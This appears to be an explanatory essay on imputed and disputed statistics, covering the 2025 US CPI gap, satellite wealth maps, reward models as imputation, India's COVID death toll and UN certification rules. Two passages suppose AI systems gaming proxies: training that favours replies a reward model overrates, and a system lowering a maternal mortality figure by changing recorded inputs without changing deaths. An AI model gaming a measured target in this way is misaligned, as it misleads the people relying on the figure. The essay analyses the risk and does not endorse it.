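Rich countries also impute missing data. The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no survey data for October's consumer price index. It couldn't collect October's prices afterwards, so it published no overall index for that month. To calculate November's index, it carried old values forward, which is one of the simplest forms of imputation.

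The effect was clearest for rents. The Bureau asks about each rented home in its sample every six months, so a different sixth of the sample comes up each month. For the homes due in October, it carried forward their April rents, which amounted to recording no rent increase that month. Rents, together with the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes, make up about a third of the index. If they were actually rising by 0.3 per cent a month, the rule lowered the whole index by about 0.1 per cent. Published annual inflation fell from 3.0 per cent in September to 2.7 per cent in November, so the rule for rents alone may explain about a third of the fall. The error was expected to disappear in April 2026, when the same homes came up again, but until then it affected a figure that central bankers, wage negotiators and investors use.

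The US Treasury also needed an October index, to calculate what it owed on inflation-linked bonds. When a month is missing, its rule is to assume that prices rose at the average monthly rate of the previous year. This took the index from 324.8 in September to 325.6, a rise of 0.25 per cent, while another part of the government assumed that rents had not risen at all.

The shutdown that caused this gap had nothing to do with the rent of any particular home. But there were no October rents from which to estimate the missing ones, so the imputed values depended entirely on an assumption about how prices move over time.

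### Wealth maps made from satellite images

The satellite estimates that Togo used to find its poorest districts are imputation on a much larger scale, since a model trained on surveyed places fills in the wealth of all the others. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) did this with about 69,000 groups of households from the Demographic and Health Surveys in Africa, measuring wealth by an index of household possessions and housing that runs from 0 to 100. Their models explained about three quarters of the variation in wealth across places left out of the training.

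Even an accurate model of this kind makes systematic errors. It is trained to minimise average error, so when an image is ambiguous, it predicts something close to the values that are common in the data. Suppose a village looks like an 80, but the training data contain one such village and thousands of similar ones at around 70. The model will predict something nearer 70. Its predictions are therefore too low for rich places and too high for poor ones, which statisticians call shrinkage towards the mean.

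Pettersson and colleagues found that a straight line often describes the fault well:

$$\hat Y = kY + m$$

where $Y$ is true wealth, $\hat Y$ is the average prediction for places with that wealth, and $k$ lies between 0 and 1. Take $k=0.6$ and $m=13$. A district with a true value of 20 gets a prediction of 25. If an aid programme raises its wealth to 30, the prediction rises to 31, so a true gain of 10 appears as a gain of 6. The constant $m$ drops out of the comparison, and only $k$ matters. An evaluator could easily cancel a good programme on the strength of such a map. In the real data $k$ averaged 0.79, so a gain of 10 would have looked like about 8.

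Pettersson and colleagues tested two corrections that need no new survey. One estimates $k$ and $m$ on surveyed places held out of training, then reverses the formula by computing $(\hat Y-m)/k$. The other, Tweedie's correction, adjusts each prediction by an amount that depends on how the predictions are distributed around it. In a simulation where the true effects were known, the effect estimated from uncorrected predictions was only about 54 per cent of the true effect. Both corrections brought the estimate to within 1 per cent of the true value.

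The results on real data were good but less dramatic. Pettersson and colleagues compared places near aid projects with other places, for 29 combinations of funder and sector. On a scale where 1 means that predicted differences match surveyed ones, the uncorrected map scored 0.958, and Tweedie's correction raised this to 0.998. The typical error fell from 0.69 to 0.57 points. Many of these differences probably reflect where funders chose to put projects, so the test shows that the map can recover gaps in wealth between places but is weaker evidence that it can detect what a project changed.

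Both corrections assume that the error in a prediction is unrelated to the programme. A programme that pays for metal roofs could break this assumption. If the new roofs change the images and raise the predictions by 6, the correction turns this into a gain of 10, although the families may have no more to live on than before. Conversely, cash that people spend on food could raise their living standards without changing the images. The tests also held out surveyed places at random, so they show little about places that no survey team could enter. Pettersson and colleagues rightly warn users not to treat corrected predictions as fully unbiased.

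They also tried an older method that penalises shrinkage during training. It almost removed the fault, with a $k$ of 0.99, but reduced the share of variation explained from about 75 per cent to between 67 and 70 per cent. The best map for comparing groups may therefore be worse at predicting individual places.

### What a validation sample buys

A more secure correction needs some direct measurements from the population in question. The method has several names, of which the best known is prediction-powered inference. Suppose a satellite model predicts the poverty rate in every district. In the 150 unsurveyed districts its predictions average 30 per cent. In the 50 surveyed ones they average 28 per cent, but the interviewers found 34. The model was 6 points too low where anyone could check, so the statistician adds 6 points elsewhere:

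$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{30}_{\text{predicted, unsurveyed}} + \underbrace{(34-28)}_{\text{average error, surveyed}} = 36$$

*The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) explains why this correction is attractive when the predictions come from a neural network that nobody fully understands. If the surveyed districts are a random sample, the corrected average is right apart from chance error, however biased the model is. A bad model only makes the estimate less precise.

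They also give a formula, from work by Broska and colleagues, for how much precision the predictions add. If $n$ cases out of $N$ have direct measurements, and the predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with the truth, the combined data are worth about

$$n_0=\frac{nN}{n+(N-n)(1-\rho^2)}$$

direct measurements. With 50 districts out of 200 and a correlation of 0.8, the government gets the equivalent of 96 surveyed districts for the price of 50. With a correlation of 0.5 it gets about 62.

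The correction fails if the interviewers went only where it was safe. Suppose the fighting has closed markets and stopped wages in the other 150 districts, but the roofs and roads look much the same from above. True poverty there is 50 per cent, but the predictions still average 30, the correction still adds 6, and the government publishes 36. If the model's errors in the surveyed districts have a standard deviation of 10 points, the uncertainty in the correction alone gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 33 to 39. Surveying more safe districts would narrow that interval but leave it centred near 36.

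The statistician can improve the estimate if the interviewers reached even a few violent districts. Suppose 10 of the 50 surveyed districts were violent, and the model was 18 points too low in those and 3 points too low in the 40 peaceful ones. The average error is still 6 points. But if 60 per cent of the unsurveyed districts are violent, the right correction is $0.6\times18+0.4\times3=12$ points, and the estimate rises from 36 to 42. This correction relies on the missing-at-random assumption, and ten districts are a small sample. Even so, they revealed the model's larger error in violent districts, which surveying more peaceful ones could not have done.

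### Reward models and AI judges

A developer training an assistant also has missing values to fill in. People judge a small share of the replies, and the reward model scores the rest. In Dell and Rambachan's terms, the human judgement is the missing value and the reward model is the imputation function, as the satellite model is for poverty. An AI judge, a language model that a developer asks to grade replies against written criteria, is also an imputation function.

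If that description is right, the methods for correcting a wealth map should also work on an AI judge, and they do when the aim is to measure a finished system. Suppose a judge approves 80 per cent of 100,000 replies. The developer picks 400 at random and has experts grade them. The judge approved 82 per cent of those 400 and the experts approved 72 per cent, so the developer subtracts 10 points from the judge's overall rate and gets 70 per cent. If the correlation between the judge and the experts is 0.8, this estimate is about as precise as one from 1,100 expert grades alone. Grading a billion more replies with the same judge would hardly improve it, because the effective number of expert grades, $n_0$, cannot exceed $n/(1-\rho^2)$, which is 1,111 when $n$ is 400. For a yes-or-no question, Dell and Rambachan think that a couple of hundred careful human labels are often enough if the model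 is reasonably accurate.

The term "missing value" fits unmade judgements less well in other respects. A household has eaten some amount whether or not an interviewer calls, but a judgement doesn't exist until someone makes it. The judgement would depend on who made it, what instructions they had and perhaps how tired they were. A value is therefore missing only once the developer has specified a procedure for producing it, such as taking the majority verdict of three trained nurses using a given set of criteria. Many developers could do this, but it takes work.

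A developer could also define a good reply as one that a particular model approves. No human judgement would then be missing, so the AI judge would impute nothing. Dell and Rambachan consider the same approach in economics and find it consistent but hard to accept, because the meaning of the concept would change with every new model or reworded prompt.

Training causes the worst problem. The places a wealth map covers stay the same while researchers check it. Training against a reward model, however, changes the assistant's replies and tends to favour those that the reward model overrates. The human judgements describe replies from an earlier version of the assistant, so the new kinds of reply had no chance of being in that sample. The country where no interviewer reached a violent district had a similar gap in its data, but here the training itself created the gap.

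A reward model imputes missing human judgments, so the statistical theory of imputation is a good guide when the model is used to estimate how people would judge a fixed set of replies. The theory's guarantees no longer hold once the model is used as a training signal, because replies are then optimized to score well on a proxy for those judgments.

Social scientists now use language models to label data in much the same way, and their checks are uneven. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers with 50 such labelling tasks. The papers reported no validation for eight of the tasks, and for 29 they defined the concept only with a word or short phrase. Some human checks were tiny, such as 50 posts out of 68,000. Dell and Rambachan describe a replication of labelling tasks from 21 published studies, in which a handful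 of rewordings of the prompt could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant.

### When several judges agree

Human labels are expensive, so one alternative is to ask several AI judges and trust the answer when they agree. This would work well if the judges made their mistakes independently. If three judges each get 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of questions, and a unanimous answer is right more than 98 per cent of the time.

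Real models make correlated errors because, as Dell and Rambachan explain, they have similar architectures, learn from overlapping text and go through similar training on human preferences, and some learn directly from other models' outputs. Researchers who compared models on benchmarks found that they tend to fail on the same questions, and that more capable models make more similar errors.

Suppose each judge is still right 80 per cent of the time, but half of its errors come from a shared blind spot covering 10 per cent of questions, and the rest are independent. A unanimous verdict is then right only 86 per cent of the time with three judges and 73 per cent with ten. Adding judges lowers the figure because they all give the same wrong answer in the blind spot, while on other questions each extra judge is another chance for an error to break a correct consensus. Disagreement therefore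 helps identify cases that a person should check, but human checks are still needed when the judges agree. The same caution applies to safety evidence from closely related models.

### When no random sample is possible

An expert can tell whether a reply is rude by reading it, so a developer can build a random validation sample for rudeness in a week. But nobody can tell from the reply alone whether it left the user better off a year later, or from a satellite image how much a family consumes. Checking these outcomes requires contact with the people concerned, which is often impossible for the cases that matter.

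Dell and Rambachan argue that the remaining option is to borrow measurements from somewhere else and say exactly what one assumes will carry over. The two main candidates for this assumption can give different answers. Suppose that in the safe districts, where 20 per cent of households are poor, a model flags 80 per cent of the poor households and 10 per cent of the others. In the conflict districts, it flags 38 per cent of all households.

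One option is to assume that the model's error rates carry over. The true share $\theta$ then has to satisfy

$$0.38 = 0.80\,\theta + 0.10\,(1-\theta)$$

which gives 40 per cent. The other is to assume that a flag means the same thing in both places. In the safe districts, 67 per cent of flagged households and 5 per cent of unflagged ones were poor, and applying those shares gives only 29 per cent.

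Neither assumption is right in general. The first is reasonable when poverty produces what the model detects, and does so in the same way everywhere. The second is reasonable when the model's output is a forecast that is equally reliable everywhere. Here the second looks doubtful, because if the conflict has made many more households poor, a flag is more likely to be correct than it was in the safe districts. But the first also fails if poor households look different from above during a war. A developer who reuses error rates from tests of last year's model relies on the first assumption, which fails if the new model's bad replies are harder to recognise.

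Officials can also ask how wrong an assumption would have to be to change their decision. Suppose the government releases emergency money when poverty exceeds 45 per cent. The satellite predictions average 30 per cent in the unsurveyed districts, so they would have to be more than 15 points too low to change the decision. In the safe districts, they were 6 points too low. People who know the area may have a view on whether such a large error is likely, even if they couldn't estimate the poverty rate. If they have no view, it is more honest to report a range of poverty rates than a single number.

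### Which uses imputed values can support

Imputed values are easiest to defend when they are used to estimate an average, because errors in both directions cancel and a random validation sample can remove the remaining bias. They can support an estimate of a national poverty rate or an assistant's overall approval rate if there is such a sample. Otherwise, they can support a range under a stated assumption.

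Correcting the average doesn't correct a ranking. Adding 6 points to every district or dividing every prediction by 0.6 leaves the order unchanged. A ranking is reliable only where the gaps between cases are larger than the errors. WHO puts maternal mortality at 748 in Chad and 692 in the Central African Republic, but the intervals are 493 to 1,248 and 333 to 1,299, so the estimates give little indication of which country's rate is higher. Both rates are far worse than that of Australia and New Zealand, at 3. Similarly, an AI judge can tell a very good assistant from a very bad one, but it may be biased towards one assistant's style, so a developer comparing two assistants of similar quality should have people check a random sample of replies from each.

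Errors don't cancel in decisions about individuals. Deciding a case from an imputed value is reasonable when waiting for a measurement would do more harm, as in Togo's pandemic programme, and people can ask for a proper assessment afterwards. Otherwise, the value is better used to choose whom to visit first. For an AI system, that means sending doubtful replies to a human reviewer and not punishing a user based only on a judge's score.

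An imputed value is least suitable as an optimisation target, because whoever optimises it can change the inputs to the imputation without changing the missing quantity. In a country with no data on maternal deaths, where the maternal mortality ratio is imputed partly from the share of births attended by skilled staff, an AI system told to lower the published ratio could do so by getting more births recorded as attended. No new death records would contradict the lower figure. Anyone who still optimises such a figure has to measure real outcomes in a new random sample after each round of changes, because the old sample describes conditions that the optimisation has since changed.

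## When the number itself is disputed

A new random sample can show an honest official that a figure is wrong, but it does little to persuade someone who rejects the sample too. Suppose the government with cash to hand out publishes a poverty rate of 36 per cent, and four people object. An aid worker objects that the survey counted only consumption, because she thinks a family deep in debt is poor however much it eats. An economist accepts consumption as the definition but thinks interviewers should have asked about the past week, because people forget what they ate a month ago. A journalist accepts the questions but points out that the ministry's own staff did the interviews. A provincial governor objects because the province's grant will shrink if its poverty rate falls.

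These disputes are over the concept, the method, the source and the consequences of the answer. More data can settle the economist's complaint, since the statistical office could ask the same households both questions and compare the answers with food diaries. An independent team could repeat a few hundred interviews to address the journalist's doubts. But data on consumption can't show the aid worker whether debt counts as poverty. The governor may privately believe the figure already, and would prefer a different grant formula to a better survey.

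It often helps to ask the objector what finding would change their mind. The journalist can name one, but the governor will probably name the answer they want. Most real disputes are harder to sort because the same people make several of these objections at once.

### How many people died in India

In May 2022 WHO estimated that India had 4.74 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, almost a third of the world total. Excess deaths are the difference between all deaths and the number expected without the pandemic. The Indian government had counted only deaths recorded as COVID-19, which came to about 481,000. A person who died of a heart attack because the hospital was full would be included only in WHO's estimate.

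WHO had no national monthly count of deaths for India. It had registrations from up to 17 of the 36 states and territories, some from official reports and some that journalists had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) explains how the modellers filled in the rest. They assumed that these states' share of national deaths stayed about the same as before the pandemic. If $Y_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of deaths in the observed states and $p$ is their usual share, then the national total is roughly

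$$\hat Y=\frac{Y_{\text{obs}}}{p}$$

and subtracting the expected deaths gives the excess. If the observed states usually have 60 per cent of India's deaths and 600,000 people die there in a month, the national figure is a million. The estimate is too high if the pandemic hit the observed states harder than the others, and the modellers called this the great unknown. The resulting interval was wide, from 3.31 to 6.45 million, as Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) report in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*.

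In February 2022, India's National Statistical Office (2022) told the UN Statistical Commission that WHO's process was not collaborative and its sources were unreliable. It said WHO should hold back its estimates for 2020 until it had dealt with members' concerns. On the day WHO published, India's health ministry gave a longer list of objections in the Press Information Bureau's *Excess Mortality Estimates by WHO* (2022).

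Some of these objections were about a different model. The ministry complained that WHO relied on the share of COVID tests that came back positive, which varied greatly across India, and on an unproven link between temperature and mortality. WHO used such predictors for countries with no death data at all, but its estimate for India used none of them.

Other objections were stronger. Data from fewer than half the states, partly collected by journalists, are a weak basis for a national total. The ministry also objected that WHO's baseline came from its Global Health Estimates, which are themselves estimates. IndiaSpend's *India's Objections To WHO COVID-19 Mortality Estimates Are Misleading, Experts Say* notes that the government had used the same estimates in its own published research, but that doesn't make them accurate. Baselines can be wrong even in countries with excellent records. Msemburi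 and colleagues had to cut their estimate of Germany's excess deaths from 195,000 to 122,000 after finding that an adjustment for missing registrations and an unreliable trend line had made expected deaths too low.

The ministry wanted WHO to use India's official death registrations instead. Two days before WHO's release, the government had published the registrations for 2020, which were only 474,806 higher than in 2019. The ministry said this showed that a toll many times the reported one was "totally removed from reality". But the lethal Delta wave came in 2021, which the new report didn't cover. According to *India wrangles with WHO over COVID-19 death figures*, WHO had put only 830,000 of its 4.74 million excess deaths in 2020.

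The ministry also claimed that 99.9 per cent of deaths in 2020 were registered. That percentage is the number of registered deaths divided by an estimate of all deaths, and the estimate was about 180,000 lower for 2020 than for 2019. The ministry had objected to estimates, but its claim relied on one that implied fewer Indians died in the first year of the pandemic than in the year before.

### What the later registrations settled

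The government released the 2021 registrations in May 2025, several years late. They showed 10.22 million deaths, compared with 8.12 million in 2020 and 7.64 million in 2019. Everyone now had the same official national count, but they still used it to reach very different totals.

| Assumption | Excess deaths, 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|
| Registrations would have grown by 6.42 per cent a year | 1.55 million |
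| Registrations would have stayed at the 2019 level, and officials registered every death | 3.1 million |
| The same, but officials registered 92 per cent of deaths | 3.3 million |
| The same, but officials registered 71.6 per cent of deaths | 4.3 million |

The top row comes from an analysis by the health ministry and a government think tank, which unnamed officials described to ThePrint in *Excess Covid deaths for 2021 stand at 15.7 lakh, not 21 lakh*. The other rows follow Gupta and Banaji (2025), *Will the Government Finally Acknowledge the Scale of India’s Covid-19 Tragedy?*. The 92 and 71.6 per cent figures come from two official Indian surveys with different estimates of how many deaths go unregistered. Gupta and Banaji prefer the lower percentage, partly because several states register many more deaths than the other survey estimates occurred there.

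The government's baseline looks too steep. Registrations grew quickly before the pandemic largely because more families were registering deaths. By the government's own figures, the registered share rose from 84.6 to 92 per cent between 2018 and 2019, while total deaths rose by only about 1 per cent. If officials were already registering 99.9 per cent of deaths in 2020, better registration could add almost nothing in 2021. If the baseline instead assumes that deaths grew by 1 per cent from the 2020 figure, the excess in 2021 alone is about 2 million, not 1.57 million. The government's trend is also too high for 2022, when it implies 9.2 million registrations but Rediff's *2021 saw 15% more deaths than 2022 due to Covid* (2025) reports 8.65 million.

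The flat baseline is probably wrong in the other direction, because registrations in 2022 were still a million higher than in 2019. A straight line between those two years gives an excess of about 2 million across 2020 and 2021, before adding unregistered deaths. This estimate is also rough, because some people still died of COVID-19 in 2022, and Gupta and Banaji have evidence that lockdowns reduced registration in 2020. A total between 2 and 4 million seems most likely, which would make WHO's central figure too high.

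State figures count against better registration as an explanation for the jump in 2021. Gujarat already registered at least 91 per cent of deaths before the pandemic, so it had little room to improve. Yet Salvatore, Wahl and Mukherjee (2025), in *India's death toll in 2021 during the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimate that the state had about 251,000 excess deaths in 2021 but reported only 5,800 deaths from COVID-19. Families needed a death certificate to claim COVID compensation, as an official told ThePrint, so some may have registered deaths that they would otherwise have left unrecorded. But most of those would have been pandemic deaths, so they belong in the total.

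The new data therefore established that the reported count of COVID deaths is too low to use as the pandemic's toll, since even the government's analysis gives more than three times as many excess deaths. It is still unclear whether the toll was nearer 2 million or 4 million, because that depends on how many deaths went unregistered and how many would have occurred without the pandemic. An independent survey asking households about deaths in those years could narrow the range further, though people's recall becomes less reliable with time.

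The dispute was probably more bitter because states were judged on the numbers. During the pandemic, the government's 2021 Economic Survey praised Uttar Pradesh, Gujarat and Bihar for containing the spread best. Kerala, which Gupta and Banaji think recorded most of its pandemic deaths, looked worse than states that recorded hardly any of theirs. States gain little from counting carefully when they are compared this way. Gupta and Banaji suspect that political pressure encouraged poor data gathering and even manipulation, which is plausible, although weak health services could have caused many of the same gaps.

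### Three dollars a day

Poverty is harder to define than death. In June 2025, the World Bank changed its definition of extreme poverty from living on less than US$2.15 a day to less than US$3.00. Its count of extremely poor people in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, although nobody's living conditions had changed.

The Bank sets its poverty line by converting the national poverty lines of low-income countries into dollars of equal purchasing power and taking the median. The old line used prices from 2017 and the new one uses prices from 2021. American prices rose by about 11 per cent between those years, which alone would have raised the line from US$2.15 to about US$2.38. Much of the remaining increase came from several poor countries raising their national lines after running better surveys of what people consume.

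Some disagreements about this change are about evidence. The Bank may have used bad price data for a country, and statisticians can collect better prices. New surveys can also change the poverty count even if the poverty line stays the same. At about the same time, the Bank added a new Indian survey that recorded more consumption than older methods had. It estimated India's extreme poverty rate in 2022–23 at about 5.3 per cent using the new line, compared with 2.3 per cent using the old one.

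Other critics reject a line of this kind however good the data are. The economist Sanjay Reddy and the philosopher Thomas Pogge argued in *How Not to Count the Poor* (2010) that the Bank's line has no fixed connection to what a person needs. The conversion between currencies reflects the prices of many things that poor people seldom buy, so the same dollar amount might pay for enough food in one country and too little in another. Reddy and Pogge would first decide what people need to be able to do, such as eat adequately, and then work out what that costs in each place. Philip Alston, a former UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, objected in 2020 that the Bank's very low line made global progress against poverty look much better than it was.

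Martin Ravallion, who helped create the Bank's original dollar-a-day line, defended it as deliberately frugal. Almost anyone would call a person below it poor, and a single line lets researchers compare countries. These arguments support using the line to track the very poorest over time. Governments and journalists fairly often go further and treat everyone above the line as no longer poor, which the arguments do little to justify.

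For an AI system told to reduce extreme poverty, the change would have added 125 million people to the problem overnight. It could also have changed the best policy, because families living on US$2.50 a day now counted as extremely poor. Anyone who gives a system such an objective should record which version of the line it uses and treat a new version as a new objective. Otherwise, a revision of the statistics will look like a failure of the policy.

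### Politics in a technical committee

Governments sometimes try to influence a measure before it has produced any figures. The SDG expert group was formally technical, but IAEG-SDGs reports that some of its members had instructions from their governments to oppose indicators considered politically sensitive. Custodian agencies also sometimes sought national ministries' support for indicators whose methods worried the group. Members at first faced heavy pressure to approve or remove particular indicators, but this eased as people got used to working together.

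An outsider would find this kind of pressure hard to detect. A statistician under government instructions can object that the method for a corruption indicator is immature, and may well be right. The group therefore still had to examine the objection, even if the government had a bad reason for making it. A useful test is whether the same member accepts equally immature methods for harmless subjects.

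Political involvement also had benefits. According to IAEG-SDGs, including corruption and violence in the goals made it more normal to measure them. Statistical offices might have avoided measuring either if the choice had been left to them.

A similar argument is going on about gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. GDP counts the cost of cleaning up a flood as output but leaves out unpaid care. In the Pact for the Future (2024), UN members asked for a small set of indicators to complement GDP, and in 2025 the Secretary-General appointed an expert group led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. Governments wanted the indicators to be both "country-owned" and "universally applicable". These aims can conflict, because a country that chooses its own indicators may choose ones that no other country uses.

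People in this field have long disagreed about whether to publish one number or several. A single index can compete with GDP for attention, but someone has to decide how much a year of life is worth in years of schooling. Ravallion called many such indices "mashups" because their makers had little theory to guide the choice of weights. In 2009 a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi favoured a dashboard of separate indicators, which needs no weights but lets each government talk about whichever indicator is improving. Small island states also have a financial stake in a broader measure, and have long complained that their income per person disqualifies them from cheap loans even though one hurricane can ruin them.

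### Can any figure be neutral?

These cases can support a much more general argument:

1. Nobody can measure poverty or wellbeing without first defining it.
2. Any definition includes a judgement about what people need or what makes a life go well.
3. Facts alone do not settle that judgement, and reasonable people disagree about it.
4. Different judgements give different figures, which favour different groups.
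5. Whoever chooses a measure therefore takes a side, so no neutral figure exists and the choice is a political act.

Most of this argument is right. The World Bank's poverty line reflects the judgements of the governments whose national lines it uses, and someone who thinks those governments are too stingy will reject it. But premise 4 is only sometimes true, because two definitions may rank policies in the same order, and then the choice between them matters less. Extreme poverty has fallen a long way since 1990 on both the old line and the new one.

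Even when a measure depends on a value judgement, some figures are more accurate than others, though people often conclude otherwise. Once someone has set the poverty line at US$3.00, the number of people below it is a matter of fact, and a survey can get it wrong. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova (2018) uses the term "mixed claims" for empirical claims like this, which contain a term that nobody can define without a value judgement. "Unemployment lowers wellbeing" is another example. She thinks scientists should keep making such claims, but should bring out the value judgements hidden in a measure, check whether people disagree about them, and consult those whom the measure affects.

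Consultation has limits, because the people consulted may still disagree and somebody has to decide whom to invite. Still, Alexandrova's proposal lets critics make two independent arguments, that US$3.00 is too little to live on and that the Bank has miscounted the people living on it.

A cleverer version of the sceptical argument applies even where the definition is easy. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. In India, an analyst who assumes that officials registered 92 per cent of deaths risks missing a million deaths, while one who assumes 71.6 per cent risks counting a million that never happened. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Gupta and Banaji come close to this by showing what each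 assumption implies. Values still have some influence, because someone has to choose which assumptions to show, but readers can see much more of what happened than they could from a single number.

The Indian case also shows that people can dispute a number fiercely without disagreeing about values. Nearly everyone agreed on what a death is, but the parties disagreed about records and baselines. Evidence has since ruled out some of their claims.

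### An AI system inside the ministry

Suppose a health ministry uses an AI system to answer the public's questions and to divide 30 oxygen plants between two provinces. The ministry publishes a pandemic death toll of 2,000 in the north and 8,000 in the south. Independent researchers, who suspect that northern hospitals recorded very few of their dead, estimate 20,000 deaths in the north and 10,000 in the south. If the system divides the plants in proportion to deaths, the north gets 6 and the south gets 24 under the official figures, while the north gets 20 and the south gets 10 under the researchers' estimates.

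The system could follow the legal authority. Voters and courts can hold a ministry responsible for its figures, and few people would want a company's software to overrule a government's statistics on its own judgement. For some tasks the official figure is correct by definition. If the law pays compensation for each death on the register, the system should use the register. But when the task depends on how many people actually died, the official count can be wrong. If the researchers are right, following it leaves the north 14 plants short because hospitals there keep poor records.

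The system could report both figures, which is probably the best answer to the public's questions if it also explains the gap. It should say that the lower figure covers deaths that doctors recorded as COVID-19, that the higher one covers all deaths above the usual number, and which of the two later evidence supports. Without that explanation, "Estimates range from 10,000 to 30,000" is true but rather useless. However, reporting both figures doesn't decide where the plants go.

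The system could look for a plan that does tolerably well under either figure. With 13 plants in the north and 17 in the south, one province is 7 plants short whichever figure is right, and the worst possible shortage is half as large as before. But this approach gives a bad figure as much influence as a good one. If the ministry cut its northern toll to zero, the system would move 3 more plants south by the same reasoning. The system therefore has to judge how credible the figures are before it balances them, and the ministry that deployed it may not welcome that judgement.

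If the ministry tells the system to say that no other estimate exists, or that the researchers have withdrawn theirs, the system should decline, because it would be deceiving the people who ask. It can still work on the allocation and tell the responsible officials that the result depends on a disputed count. Refusing to allocate any plants would hurt patients in both provinces and would not settle the dispute.

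How far the system defers should depend on the kind of dispute. If the ministry and its critics disagree about what should count as a pandemic death for compensation, a legitimate government can decide, and the system can apply that decision while saying that others would define it differently. If they disagree about how many people died, the system should look at the evidence. If they are really arguing about which province gets the money, a better death count won't settle the argument, and officials should debate the allocation openly.

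Work on pluralistic alignment, which asks how an AI system should serve people whose values conflict, fits the first of these situations best. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three forms of it. A model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular viewpoint on request, or give answers in the same proportions as a population would. All three have some appeal for the question of whether debt counts as poverty. The third would be a bad way to answer a question about deaths, because even if 70 per cent of citizens believe the official toll, that is not evidence that it is right.

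LaCroix treats conflict between the people a system serves as a separate source of misalignment. A system can be accurate and transparent and still serve one group at the expense of another. The ministry chose this system and can change its instructions, while a bereaved family in the north may never learn that a count of deaths determined where the oxygen went. LaCroix argues that institutions must give affected people a way to contest such decisions. Statistical offices usually make that easier by publishing one figure for everybody, along with the method. An AI system may give thousands of people slightly different answers in private, so critics need access to its instructions and sources before they can challenge those answers.

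## Who certifies a measurement

In the Indian dispute, WHO and the health ministry each stood by their own death toll, and there was no body they both accepted to decide which figure to use. Such disputes are rare for most official figures because someone users trust has certified them. Certification is a decision by a recognised party that a measurement is good enough for a stated use.

Certifying a figure is a different job from producing, validating or using it, though the same people often do several of these. Suppose a government that plans to give cash to poor families gets a new poverty survey. Interviewers and statisticians produce the figures. A second team validates them by revisiting 300 households, and finds that the first interviewers missed about 8 per cent of what families consume. A certifier then has to decide whether the figures are accurate enough for each intended use.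 If the shortfall is about the same everywhere, they are probably good enough for dividing a budget between provinces. They are worse for deciding which families get paid, because some families just above the poverty line would appear to be below it. The certifier could approve the first use and refuse the second, and the government might still use the figures for both.

Approval is informative only if the certifier sometimes refuses. Suppose 20 of every 100 figures are badly wrong. If the certifier approves everything, an approved figure still has a 20 per cent chance of being badly wrong. If it approves the 80 sound figures and rejects 15 of the 20 bad ones, 5 of the 85 approved figures are badly wrong, or about 6 per cent.

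### Five arrangements

Most figures are vouched for only by their producers. This costs little, and producers know their data better than anyone. It works tolerably well when they publish their methods and would suffer if caught in a serious error, but badly when whoever pays them wants a particular answer.

A country can also appoint an independent regulator. In Britain, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) reviews statistics against a code of practice and accredits those that comply. OSR's *State of the Statistical System 2026* explains that the regulator can suspend or cancel accreditation for substantial breaches of the code. Regulators can check a whole system of statistics, but they depend on the state for their money and powers.

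Lenders and treaty bodies review the figures that matter to them. The International Monetary Fund requires economic data from its members, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, checks government deficits because EU rules limit them. The government under review doesn't control these bodies, but they look at only a few statistics and tend to act slowly and diplomatically.

Under a consent arrangement, an outside body makes the estimate and the country being measured decides whether it can be published. The UN uses this arrangement for many Sustainable Development Goal (SDG) figures. The country may know of errors that nobody else could spot, but it also has the strongest interest in the result.

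Finally, outsiders can replicate a figure from their own data without asking permission. They can be very persuasive, but they have no authority, so a government can ignore them or, as Argentina did, fine them.

### When silence counts as agreement

The UN's consent rules apply when a country has supplied no figure for an SDG indicator, or one that does not follow the international definition. The agency in charge then often fills the gap with a modelled estimate. IAEG-SDGs' *Guidelines on Data Flows and Global Data Reporting for Sustainable Development Goals* (2018) recommend the following steps:

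1. The agency chooses a method and data on statistical grounds alone and calculates a value.
2. It sends the value to the country's statistical office or named contact, with the method and the likely errors.
3. The country has a month to comment and can ask for more time.
4. If the country agrees, the agency publishes the value. If the country has not answered after a month and a reminder, the agency treats the silence as agreement.
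5. If the country objects, it is expected to give reasons, and the two sides look for a solution.
6. If they find none, the UN leaves the national value out of its global database but may still use it in regional and global totals.

The UN has a good statistical reason for the last step, in which it relies on a figure it has withheld. Suppose there are ten countries of equal size, five with a poverty rate of 20 per cent and five with 40. The true average is 30. If three of the poorer countries refuse publication and the UN drops their values, the average of the rest is under 26. The data are then not missing at random, and including the withheld values removes the bias. The secrecy is weak, though, because if only one country refuses, anyone can subtract the nine published values from the total and recover the tenth.

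The rules have a more serious problem when the data come from outside the national statistical system, such as from a research institute or polling company. In 2019 two FAO statisticians, Gennari and Kalamvrezos Navarro, called it a catch-22 in *Validation of methods and data for SDG indicators*. An agency must ask the country's permission because the source is unofficial, and most countries refuse for the same reason. These countries have usually produced no figure of their own, so the database has nothing for them. Many refused even where the approved method explicitly allowed outside data as a stopgap.

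Gennari and Kalamvrezos Navarro argue that the rules mix up two decisions. The expert group decides through its tier system whether a method is sound, and a country should only check that the agency applied it properly. But the guidelines also let a country object to "the indicator value itself". A country could therefore accept the method, the source and the calculation and still block the result, presumably for political reasons. It can also block this year's estimate after approving last year's, even if the agency produced both the same way.

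The agencies' own coordinating committee had proposed letting them publish a disputed estimate under certain conditions, next to the national figure if there was one. The expert group rejected the proposal.

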